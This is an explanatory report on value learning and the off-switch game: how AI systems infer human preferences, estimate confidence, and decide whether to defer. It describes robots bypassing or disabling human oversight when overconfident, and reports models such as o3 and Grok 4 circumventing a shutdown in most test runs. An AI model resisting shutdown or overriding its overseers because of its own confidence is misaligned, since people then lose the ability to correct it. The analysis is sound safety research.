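# Robustness of confidence estimates in value learning from human feedback

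## How a machine infers what people want, and how sure it is

Value learning means having a machine infer what people want from their behaviour, choices or judgements, and act on it. AI researchers turned to it because goals written by hand go wrong in ways that designers easily miss. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an example from a textbook, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

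In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed three principles for avoiding this sort of trouble. The machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) builds on these principles. A machine that follows them needs a confidence estimate, a statement of how sure it is about a reward or a preference, such as a probability, a variance or an interval. It acts when its confidence is high, and asks, waits or leaves things alone when its confidence is low. Its safety therefore depends on the estimate being right, especially in situations unlike those it learned from.

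Suppose a robot helps its owner, Ruth, in her kitchen. Ruth has views about what to cook, what to throw away and when the dishwasher should run, but she has never written them down and probably couldn't. The robot has to infer them from what she does.

### Rewards from behaviour

The standard formal version of this task is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and the machine looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. IRL works in reverse, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, framed it as extracting a reward function from behaviour that the observer takes to be optimal.

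Behaviour rarely singles out one reward function. A reward of zero everywhere fits anything Ruth might do, since no action then beats any other. Less trivially, if she keeps a chipped cup on the top shelf, she may want to protect it, hide it or keep it away from her grandson. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir gave an example with only four states in which at least three kinds of reward function explain the same choices. They concluded that the learner should hold a probability distribution over rewards instead of picking one.

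Bayesian IRL builds that distribution. It starts from a prior, which gives each candidate reward function a probability before any evidence comes in. The candidates usually differ in a set of numbers, the reward parameters, which researchers write as θ: how much Ruth cares about speed against tidiness, say. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that puts most rewards near zero where few things matter to the person, and one with peaks at the high and low ends where a task has a handful of goals. The likelihood then gives the probability that the person would have acted as she did if a particular θ were the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales:

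P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the machine's belief once it has seen the evidence.

The likelihood needs a model of how people act. If the robot assumed that Ruth always takes the best action, a single slip could rule out the truth for good. So most researchers assume a noisily rational human, who picks better options more often but not always:

P(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/β)

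Here Q(a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a and acts well from then on, and β measures the noise in her choices. As β approaches 0, she becomes certain to take the best action, and as β grows, her choices become closer to random. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses β in this sense, as does the rest of this report. Many other papers, including the one by Bajgar and colleagues, use β in the opposite sense, so that a higher value means a more rational person.

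In a kitchen task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes) and cannot tell the robot which. Suppose the human is Ruth, one slice of bread and the meat are already out, and the robot's prior is 50% for each meal. Ruth reaches for a tomato instead of a second slice of bread. If a useful ingredient is worth 1 to her and a useless one 0, then with β = 0.5 she takes the tomato about 88% of the time when she wants soup, and about 12% of the time, by mistake, when she wants a sandwich. The posterior for soup is then 88%, and a second tomato raises it to 98%. With β = 2, for a much more absent-minded Ruth, the same two tomatoes give 62% and then 73%.

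Ruth did the same thing in both runs. The robot's confidence came partly from what she did with the tomatoes and partly from an assumption about how careful she is. The robot could not detect from that evidence that the assumption was wrong.

The width of the posterior sometimes makes no difference to what a machine should do. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a machine that will learn nothing further and maximizes its average reward should behave as if the mean reward under its posterior were the true reward. Two such robots with the same mean would act the same way, even if one were much more uncertain than the other. Uncertainty matters when the machine can still learn something, or when its designers care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about the average.

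Most large-scale uses of IRL, such as route-finding in Google Maps and self-driving cars, still learn a single best-guess reward. Bajgar and colleagues want the whole posterior because several rewards explain the same behaviour equally well however many demonstrations the learner sees, and because in practice it sees only a limited number. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a realistic problem, and an approximation can itself misstate confidence. They point out that an earlier fast method produced posteriors far narrower than the correct ones because it tied its rewards to a single estimate of the Q-values. Their own method keeps the uncertainty about Q-values and is the first in Bayesian IRL to learn from raw pixels. They tested it only in simulation, on tasks including gridworlds, a lunar lander and two Atari games.

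### The assistance game

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine only watches a person act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified two problems with this. First, a robot that adopted Ruth's reward function would want coffee for itself every morning, when it should want Ruth to have coffee. Second, Ruth teaches the robot poorly if she just makes her own coffee efficiently. She would do better to show it where the spare beans are, answer its occasional questions about the buttons, and guide it as it tries to make coffee.

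The assistance game, introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), has two players, a human H and a robot R. At the start, a state of the world s and a set of reward parameters θ are drawn from a prior that both players know. Only H observes θ. At every step, both players observe the state, choose their actions and see what the other chose, and both receive the same reward, r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Because they share this reward, the robot gains by learning what the human wants and the human gains by helping it learn, so neither teaching nor learning has to be programmed as a separate goal.

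A toy example in the same paper shows how this can lead a person to act differently than she would on her own. She makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. She values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49, so on her own turn two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she made two staples, the robot would infer that she strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9 to her, whereas 50 of each would be worth 50. She therefore does best to make one of each, even though this loses 0.02 on her own turn. A robot that assumed she was maximising her immediate reward would misinterpret her choice.

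Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the players lose nothing if they base their behaviour only on the current state, the robot's belief about θ and, in the human's case, θ itself. What Ruth has shown the robot then affects its behaviour only through that belief. This simplifies the mathematics, but it also means that only further evidence can correct a distorted belief, and the robot will again interpret that evidence through its model of Ruth.

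For years these games had around ten possible goals or fewer. Then, in *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. With its help, a simulated human took 158 building actions instead of about 200, and the completed share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too tall and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

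### Learning from comparisons

Today's chatbots mostly learn from people by another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, which learns to score answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Ruth's robot could learn this way too, if it showed her pairs of photographs of a tidied kitchen and she picked the one she liked better in each pair.

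Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if answer y scores r(y) and answer y' scores r(y'), a person prefers y with probability σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. This is the noisily rational rule with two options and β = 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which makes the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points, and 2.13 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by 2 points.

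A standard reward model gives each answer a single score. The 88% is how often people would choose y if the scores were exactly right. Although it looks like a confidence estimate, it doesn't indicate whether the scores rest on ten thousand similar comparisons or on none. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in reward models, criticises standard RLHF for neglecting this uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds no principled notion of uncertainty in a standard single-score model. An uncertainty-aware reward model adds an interval to each score. If y scores 2 and y' scores 1, a standard model would report only a 73% probability that a person prefers y. If each score could be off by 1 in either direction, y's lead could be anything from −1 to 3, and the probability anything from 27% to 95%.

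Laidlaw and colleagues describe the same gap on the assistant's side. RLHF trains the assistant to produce single answers that annotators rate highly, which makes it less likely to ask what the user meant.

### Doubt, noise and disagreement

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence, and more data could reduce it. If the robot does not know whether Ruth wants the chipped cup kept, it can find out by asking her. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real noise or disagreement in the feedback, and more data does not reduce it. Ruth drinks tea on some mornings and coffee on others, with no pattern, so after a thousand mornings the robot will know the proportions very well but still be unable to predict which she will drink tomorrow. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) makes the same distinction with a die: one could find out how many sides it has, but not which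 face it will land on.

The same forecast can reflect different mixes of the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to Ruth saying yes to a certain dish 90% of the time and to her saying yes 10% of the time. Its overall forecast is 50%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is then 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from uncertainty about which rate is correct and 0.09 from the unpredictability that would remain if the rate were known. If the robot had instead established that she says yes exactly half the time, the forecast and variance would be the same, but all of the variance would be aleatoric. Watching a few more dinners would help only in the first case, where the robot can still learn which rate is correct.

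This split is harder to maintain when the feedback comes from more than one person. Suppose Ruth wants the dishwasher to run at night, when power is cheap, and her partner Sam, a light sleeper, wants it to run by day. They answer the robot's comparisons equally often, and the robot doesn't record who answered. A Bradley–Terry model trained on their answers gives both options the same score, as it would for one person who didn't care. After 10,000 comparisons, the margin of error on the difference in scores is only about 0.04, so the robot is nearly certain that its users are indifferent, even though both have a preference.

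Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's feedback but that the model never receives. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that including the information makes an answer 1 unit less valuable to 80% of users and 10 units more valuable to the other 20%. Including it raises the average value by 1.2 units, yet users prefer the answer without it in four out of five comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning ranks options by their average win rate against the alternatives, a voting rule called the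 Borda count. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements behind two datasets of language-model answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. More than three-quarters of those disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. Standard reward models still favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every annotator's vote rather than only the majority's. Hahami and colleagues point to a further loss of information in the labels, because Bradley–Terry training treats a 51% preference the same as a 99% preference.

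*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement as noise when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear instructions, which better procedures can often fix, and as signal when it comes from people's beliefs and experience. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that some annotators have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. When they filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. An even split over the dishwasher could therefore come from carelessness, from a real clash between Ruth and Sam, or from two people who had never thought about the dishwasher. The robot should respond differently in each case, but it can't distinguish them from the vote tally alone.

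### What it means for confidence to be right

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of guesses that are right in a given set. If the robot makes 100 guesses with 90% confidence and 90 are right, it is calibrated on those guesses. If 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting predictions into bins by stated confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share that were right in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

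People often confuse calibration with two other good qualities, and an invented example shows the difference. Three robots each make the same 200 guesses about what Ruth would prefer, 100 on everyday jobs and 100 on odd ones. Each is right about 90 of the everyday jobs and 60 of the odd ones, so all three are 75% accurate. They differ only in how sure they are.

| Robot | Confidence on everyday jobs (90% right) | Confidence on odd jobs (60% right) | Calibrated over all 200? | Surer on everyday jobs than on odd ones? |
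| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 75% | 75% | Yes | No |
| C | 99% | 95% | No | Yes |

Robot C has an expected calibration error of 0.22, but it ranks its cases well. If Ruth were willing to answer exactly 100 questions, C would ask all of them about the odd jobs, as it should. But under the rule "act without asking whenever you are at least 90% sure", it never asks and gets 40 odd jobs wrong. Under the same rule, Robot A does the everyday jobs without asking and asks about the odd ones, while Robot B asks about everything.

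It therefore matters whether an experiment tests ranking or calibration. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) sorts test cases by estimated uncertainty, keeps the less uncertain half and measures the prediction error there. This tests only ranking, because multiplying every uncertainty by ten would not change the result. *RewardUQ* measures calibration separately. It also counts how often a reward model is confident and wrong, the combination that causes harm when a machine acts without asking.

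Robot B is perfectly calibrated over the full 200 jobs, but it is off by 15 points on each half, underconfident about everyday jobs and overconfident about odd ones. In a house where every job is odd, it would still report 75% confidence while getting 60% right, even though the robot itself had not changed. Calibration depends on both the machine and the set of cases, so a calibratediting system can become miscalibrated under a distribution shift, a difference between the cases it learned from and those it now faces. Robot A would stay calibrated in this house because its confidence was right within each group, but no record of everyday and odd jobs can show how it would do on a third kind.

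Nobody can look up Ruth's reward function, so researchers have to check a machine's estimates against something else. They score reward models against annotators' choices. Bajgar and colleagues, working with small gridworlds, check their posterior against a slower, more exact calculation of the same posterior. Both checks are sensible, but a machine could pass either one and still be confidently wrong about what people want, because the annotators shared a mistake or the calculation assumed the wrong β.

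### From evidence to action

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to throw out the chipped cup. It gains 1 point if Ruth doesn't want the cup and loses 20 if she does. Asking her first loses 0.5 points because it bothers her. The robot should therefore act without asking only if it is more than 97.5% sure that she doesn't want the cup. It is 99% sure, so it throws the cup out. But if Ruth wants 10% of such cups, throwing them out without asking loses 1.1 points per cup on average, whereas asking would gain 0.4. The robot's values and decision rule were fine, but its confidence was nine percentage points too high.

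Confidence estimates also matter when more than crockery is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed with their off-switch game that a robot's uncertainty about what a person wants can give it a reason to let her switch it off. In both cases, the machine uses evidence about people to estimate its confidence, then uses that estimate to decide whether to act or ask, and people's safety depends on that decision. A false answer from Ruth, a bad assumption about how she behaves or a strange object on the counter can each distort the estimate. The machine will then base its decision on a wrong number, even though it applies its decision rule correctly.

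## Why uncertainty about the goal leads a machine to defer

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, even if nobody programmed it to survive, because it cannot reach the goal once someone has switched it off. As Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the off-switch game to work out when a machine would leave its switch alone. It has to be unsure what the human wants, and it has to treat her use of the switch as evidence about what she wants. Such a machine defers, which means it lets a human decide, or accepts a human's correction, instead of acting on its own estimate. The case for building machines this way rests almost entirely on proofs about idealised players and on small simulations, with very little evidence from working assistants.

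### The off-switch game

Suppose Ruth's robot has a plan for rearranging her kitchen cupboards. Let U be what the new arrangement would be worth to Ruth, which is negative if it would make her worse off. Ruth knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can go ahead without giving her a chance to stop it, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can show her the plan and wait, in which case she either lets it proceed, for U, or switches it off, for 0. As in any assistance game, the robot and Ruth receive the same payoff. Disabling an off switch and acting without asking count as the same move in this game, since Ruth can't stop the robot either way.

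If the robot doesn't ask, the best it can do is to act when it expects U to be positive and switch off otherwise. That is worth max{E[U], 0}, where E stands for the average under the robot's belief. If it asks, the plan goes ahead with probability π(U), the chance that Ruth approves a plan worth U to her, so asking is worth E[π(U)U]. The incentive to wait is the difference between the two:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

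The robot asks when Δ is positive.

Suppose Ruth is perfectly rational, and so approves the plan if U is at least 0 and refuses it otherwise. Asking then yields U when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad. The robot can't do better by acting or switching off, so Δ cannot be negative, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved as their Theorem 1. They also proved that Δ is above zero whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. If the robot expects the plan to be good, Δ is the expected damage that Ruth would prevent, which equals the probability that the plan is bad multiplied by the average damage if it is. Even a robot that is 99% sure of its plan therefore has a reason to ask, though it may be a very weak one.

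The argument fails if the robot treats Ruth's decision as unrelated to U. Suppose she switches the robot off half the time, regardless of U. Waiting is then worth half of E[U], and the robot can always do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off. It has a reason to protect the switch only because Ruth tends to press it when the plan is bad. The argument also requires the robot to be uncertain about U. If it is already certain, it gains nothing by asking a rational Ruth and expects to do worse by asking a Ruth who makes mistakes.

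### Mistakes by the human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because its task is clear and a toddler's opinion of its driving is worth very little. Most people are somewhere between the toddler and the perfectly rational Ruth, so the paper goes on to use the noisily rational human:

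π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

With β = 1, Ruth would wrongly refuse a plan worth 1 to her about 27% of the time and a plan worth 3 about 5% of the time, so her mistakes are mostly about choices that matter little.

The paper also assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal (Gaussian) distribution, with a mean μ, which is its best guess, and a standard deviation σ, which is its uncertainty. A standard identity for normal distributions then splits the value of asking into two parts:

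E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly Ruth's chance of approving rises as the plan gets better. Subtracting max{μ, 0} gives Theorem 2:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

C is the event that Ruth corrects the robot by overruling what it would have done by itself. If the robot expects the plan to be good, a correction means that she switches the robot off. The term |μ|Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if her corrections were unrelated to U, because with probability Pr(C) it would give up a plan that it values at μ. The term σ²E[π′] is what the robot gains because her corrections depend on U. The variance σ² measures how much there is to learn about U, and E[π′] measures how closely her decision follows U. For a noisily rational human, the slope π′ equals π(1 − π)/β, so it is small if she is very noisy or if the robot can already predict her answer.

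Suppose two robots both estimate that the new cupboards would be worth 1 to Ruth, but one is unsure of its estimate and the other is confident.

| | Unsure robot (σ = 2) | Confident robot (σ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Its probability that the plan is bad | 31% | 0.003% |
| Δ if Ruth is rational | 0.40 | 0.000002 |
| Δ if Ruth is noisy (β = 1) | 0.56 − 0.35 = 0.21 | 0.01 − 0.27 = −0.26 |
| What it does when Ruth is noisy | Asks | Goes ahead without asking |

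The best guess, the decision rule and Ruth are the same in both columns. The robot went from asking Ruth to bypassing her only because it became more confident.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives the exact threshold for normal beliefs. The robot will wait only if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β), which in this example means a σ of at least 1.41. Because σ is squared, deference disappears quickly as confidence grows. The unsure robot would keep asking Ruth until β reached 2, whereas the confident robot would stop at a β of about 0.03. The confident robot's σ is 8 times smaller, so its tolerance for her mistakes is 64 times smaller.

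The normal distribution and the noisily rational human make the mathematics easier, but the trade-off doesn't depend on them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any belief and any pattern of human error. It shows that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how often the human decides correctly in each case. A robot that would otherwise go ahead should ask whenever the expected harm the human would prevent outweighs the expected good the human would block by mistake. The confident robot expects Ruth to prevent almost no harm and to block the plan about 27% of the time, so it doesn't ask.

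### The cost of too much and too little confidence

The confident robot may be right not to ask. If its belief is correct, only about one such plan in 30,000 is bad, and asking Ruth, whose answers are noisy, would mostly block good plans. But suppose it believes σ is 0.25 when the evidence supports only a σ of 2. Then 31% of the plans it carries out without asking are bad for Ruth, and it earns an average of 1.00 per plan, when it could have earned 1.21 by asking.

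An underconfident robot, which believes σ is 2 when it should be 0.25, also loses value. It asks every time and averages about 0.74 per plan instead of 1.00, because Ruth keeps turning down good plans. Its average loss is slightly larger than the overconfident robot's, 0.26 against 0.21. But its loss comes from leaving the cupboards as they were, while the overconfident robot does things that Ruth would have stopped. If she can't undo them, the average understates the harm they do.

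Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise concluded that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They modelled a robot that receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants, and varied how uncertain the robot was after seeing it. The average value to customers was highest when the robot's uncertainty equalled that of the correct Bayesian posterior. Making the robot more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

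Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, brought the theory closer to machine learning by having the robot learn from comparisons. In each of 1,000 simulations, they generated an artificial human with her own tastes and gave the robot 30 of her noisy choices between pairs of options. They then computed whether the robot should act, do nothing or defer. The robot never deferred when it kept only its best estimate of her tastes, but it did defer when it kept a posterior. The choice among three approximations for calculating the posterior made fairly little difference.

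A standard reward model, which gives each answer one score, is a single best estimate of this kind. An assistant that relied on one in the off-switch game would have no reason to consult an error-prone human. The simulations show that a machine needs some measure of uncertainty to defer, but they reveal little about what happens when that measure is wrong. Benavoli and colleagues assumed that the human and the robot share a correct prior, which they acknowledge is unlikely in real applications.

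### What the argument assumes

The argument that an uncertain machine will defer depends on five premises:

1. The machine's belief about U is right, including how wide it is.
2. The human's choice carries information about U.
3. The human can see what matters to the decision.
4. Asking her costs little.
5. The machine has no other source of information about U.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three of these as conditions for the result: calibrated uncertainty, a human whose interventions are rational enough, and no other source of the same information. The other two come from later work on the game.

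The calculations above show how much depends on the width of the belief. Both the width and the centre can be wrong, because they come from a prior and a model of human behaviour that somebody had to choose. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that the right prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to specify as the right reward function, and the off-switch game was meant to avoid having to specify a reward function. Some newer proposals, including Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) and *The Oversight Game* (2025), do not rely on uncertainty about preferences.

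### How much a human's answer reveals

Neth examined the reliability of human answers with an example from Russell, in which a robot called Rob decides whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would want it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her real preference. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, Rob does better to book without asking.

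Rob stops asking after so few misleading answers because it was so confident to begin with. In Russell's original version, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60. With this wider range, Rob would be less confident, and by the same arithmetic it would keep asking until about 31% of Alice's answers were misleading.

If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then choose for itself, hearing the answer would never make it worse off on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared their result to the theorem behind this, which says that free information never hurts a rational decision maker. But if 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, Rob would book the hotel even after hearing a no, because it would still expect the booking to be worth about 2.8 to her. Neth's example shows that a machine can value information from a person and still overrule them.

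That theorem about free information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, also depends on the machine maximising its average payoff and being certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth notes that some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcome can lead a machine to turn down free information, because any new evidence might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also too slow for large problems, so real machines will only approximate it. A machine that gives any probability to updating wrongly should refuse to learn in some situations, though Neth doesn't estimate how often they would come up. This matters mainly to people who want a proof that a machine will always defer.

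Thorstad (2026) defends the core idea in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, arguing that a request to shut down is a credible sign that something terrible may happen if the machine carries on, especially if people can express how strongly they feel. The request should make the machine take rare catastrophes more seriously, and because catastrophes are so harmful, many machines would then prefer to shut down. Thorstad thinks anyone who expects otherwise has to explain why a machine would be badly confused about human preferences, or indifferent to them, even after people had stated them emphatically.

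Much of this disagreement depends on whether people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In Neth's example, Alice is as likely to mislead Rob about a disaster as about something trivial. A noisily rational human almost never approves a disaster, and Thorstad's emphatic objector is similar. Thorstad's picture seems more realistic when an alarmed operator is shouting at a machine to stop, and Neth's when a person has misunderstood the plan or someone has tampered with their message.

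Even so, an emphatic objection may not stop a machine that was very overconfident beforehand. Suppose a machine puts the chance that a plan would cause disaster at one in a million, and the chance that people would object to a safe plan at 1%. After an objection, it would raise its estimate of the chance of disaster to only about one in 10,000. If the disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as the plan would be good, the machine would still go ahead, even if it cared about people, because its initial estimate was far too low.

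Experiments on language models offer only loose evidence here, because developers did not build these models to hold an explicit belief about U. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or by giving the reason for the shutdown. Clearer requests evidently helped, but we can't tell from these results whether the models treated them as evidence about what people wanted.

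Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, expect human error to get worse as a machine's proposals get longer. Ruth can easily judge whether the robot should move one jar, but she would find it much harder to judge a plan for the whole week that branches on her yes or no at each stage. A robot that knows this will be more willing to ignore her when she tells it to stop. Freedman and Gleave suggest that people should approve only plans in which the robot checks with them before every small, simple action. Ruth would then need to check only that the plan has the robot ask her each time, and afterwards judge one easy step at a time.

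A commenter on their post objected that small actions aren't always easy to judge. If a machine asked a person to approve each bit it sent over the internet, she could understand every question without knowing what the message would do. The person who replied accepted the concern and added that nobody knows in general what size of action people judge best. The commenter also thought that human irrationality matters less than it seems, provided the robot knows exactly how the human is irrational. Irrationality is a much bigger problem for a robot that has the wrong model of it.

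### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that Ruth knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption while keeping the human perfectly rational and the shared payoff intact. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files, and her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability. Only she knows which. The machine has obtained some code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the machine knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

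| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code yields −1 on average, and to approve on version 2.0, where it yields +2, for an expected payoff of 1. The pair can raise this to 1.75 if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code at worst fails harmlessly, but modern code can crash the computer, so the human's knowledge is useful there.

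In this example, the machine's probabilities and the human's are both correct. The machine acts alone because it has information that the human lacks and the game gives it no other way to share it. So when an AI system bypasses a person, that doesn't by itself show that its confidence was wrong. *The Oversight Game* describes the finding as directly relevant to overseeing systems more capable than their overseers.

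Garber and colleagues proved that the machine can always defer without loss if the human's observations contain everything useful in the machine's. This extends the original result to humans who don't know everything. However, giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always asks the human when she can see only the first digit of her version number. If she can see the whole number, the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the machine asks about only one of the two types of code.

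Better communication can have the same effect. If the machine can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing one more can, in some cases, take it from always asking to almost never asking. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise outside their constructed examples. They also ask why anyone should mind if the machine bypasses the human to get her a higher payoff. They answer that the payoff in a model may leave out some of what people care about, so a designer may reasonably give up some of that payoff to keep the human in charge.

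### The price of asking

So far we have assumed that asking takes none of Ruth's time or attention. If it does take some, the robot should ask only when Δ is greater than the value of that time and attention. With a rational Ruth, Δ is 0.40 for the unsure robot in the earlier table but only 0.000002 for the confident one, so almost any demand on her time would stop the confident robot from asking. Benavoli and colleagues proved that if there is any penalty for communicating, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

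The burden of answering questions also weakens the remedy for human error. If a robot breaks a plan into small steps and asks about each one, the number of questions grows with the length of the task. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. It would hardly ever do anything its owner disliked, but she would find it practically useless. A good assistant will therefore sometimes act without asking, based on its own estimate of which questions are worth her time. That estimate depends on the robot's confidence, so an overconfident robot will skip the questions it most needs to ask.

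### Other ways to learn

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about U, which they acknowledged as an important limitation. If there were another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide. In the earlier example, asking a noisy Ruth is worth 1.21 to the unsure robot. If it could find out the exact value of U another way, perhaps by going through years of her messages, it could expect 1.40. A perfectly rational Ruth would already give it 1.40, so the other source would add nothing. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to learn, but it will learn from the person at the switch only if she is at least as good a source as the alternatives.

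Later rounds can provide such an alternative. The original game has only one round, so a robot that shuts down gives up no later rounds. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds in which the robot has two possible actions, one good for the human and one bad. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut off. It correctly concludes that the action is bad. But 99 rounds remain, and it could propose the other action in the next one, so it stays on.

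They fix this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without telling the robot to shut off. She can use it if she thinks the robot might still have something useful to offer. If she tells the robot to shut off instead, a robot that believes she is rational can conclude that it has nothing better to propose, so it no longer has a reason to stay on. This restores deference in the repeated game, but it again relies on the human choosing correctly between the replies.

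Other machines can also change a machine's incentive to defer. Agrawal and colleagues describe two advertising agents under one marketing manager, who is noisily rational with β = 1. Each agent controls one campaign, and expects its own to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, each with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget. If the other agent were switched off, either agent would ask the manager before launching. The margin is small, because an agent would launch without asking if it expected its campaign to be worth more than 0.5. When both agents are active, one that waits risks the manager running only the other campaign. The game's only stable outcome in pure strategies is for both to launch without asking. The agents still defer if the value of the two actions together is the sum of their separate values, but Agrawal and colleagues found that even small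 departures from this can stop them from deferring.

Freedman and Gleave find the way their robots fail somewhat reassuring. Most of the robots pause or look for more information when they should shut down, and they are unlikely to carry out the plan that the human has just rejected. This is much less dangerous than defiance, so Freedman and Gleave suggest that researchers study degrees of deference instead of asking only whether a machine always defers. Their reassurance applies to a robot that still believes a refusal, but Neth's Rob, who is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel and knows that 2% of her answers are misleading, would book it even after she said no.

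## How uncertainty is turned into caution in unfamiliar situations

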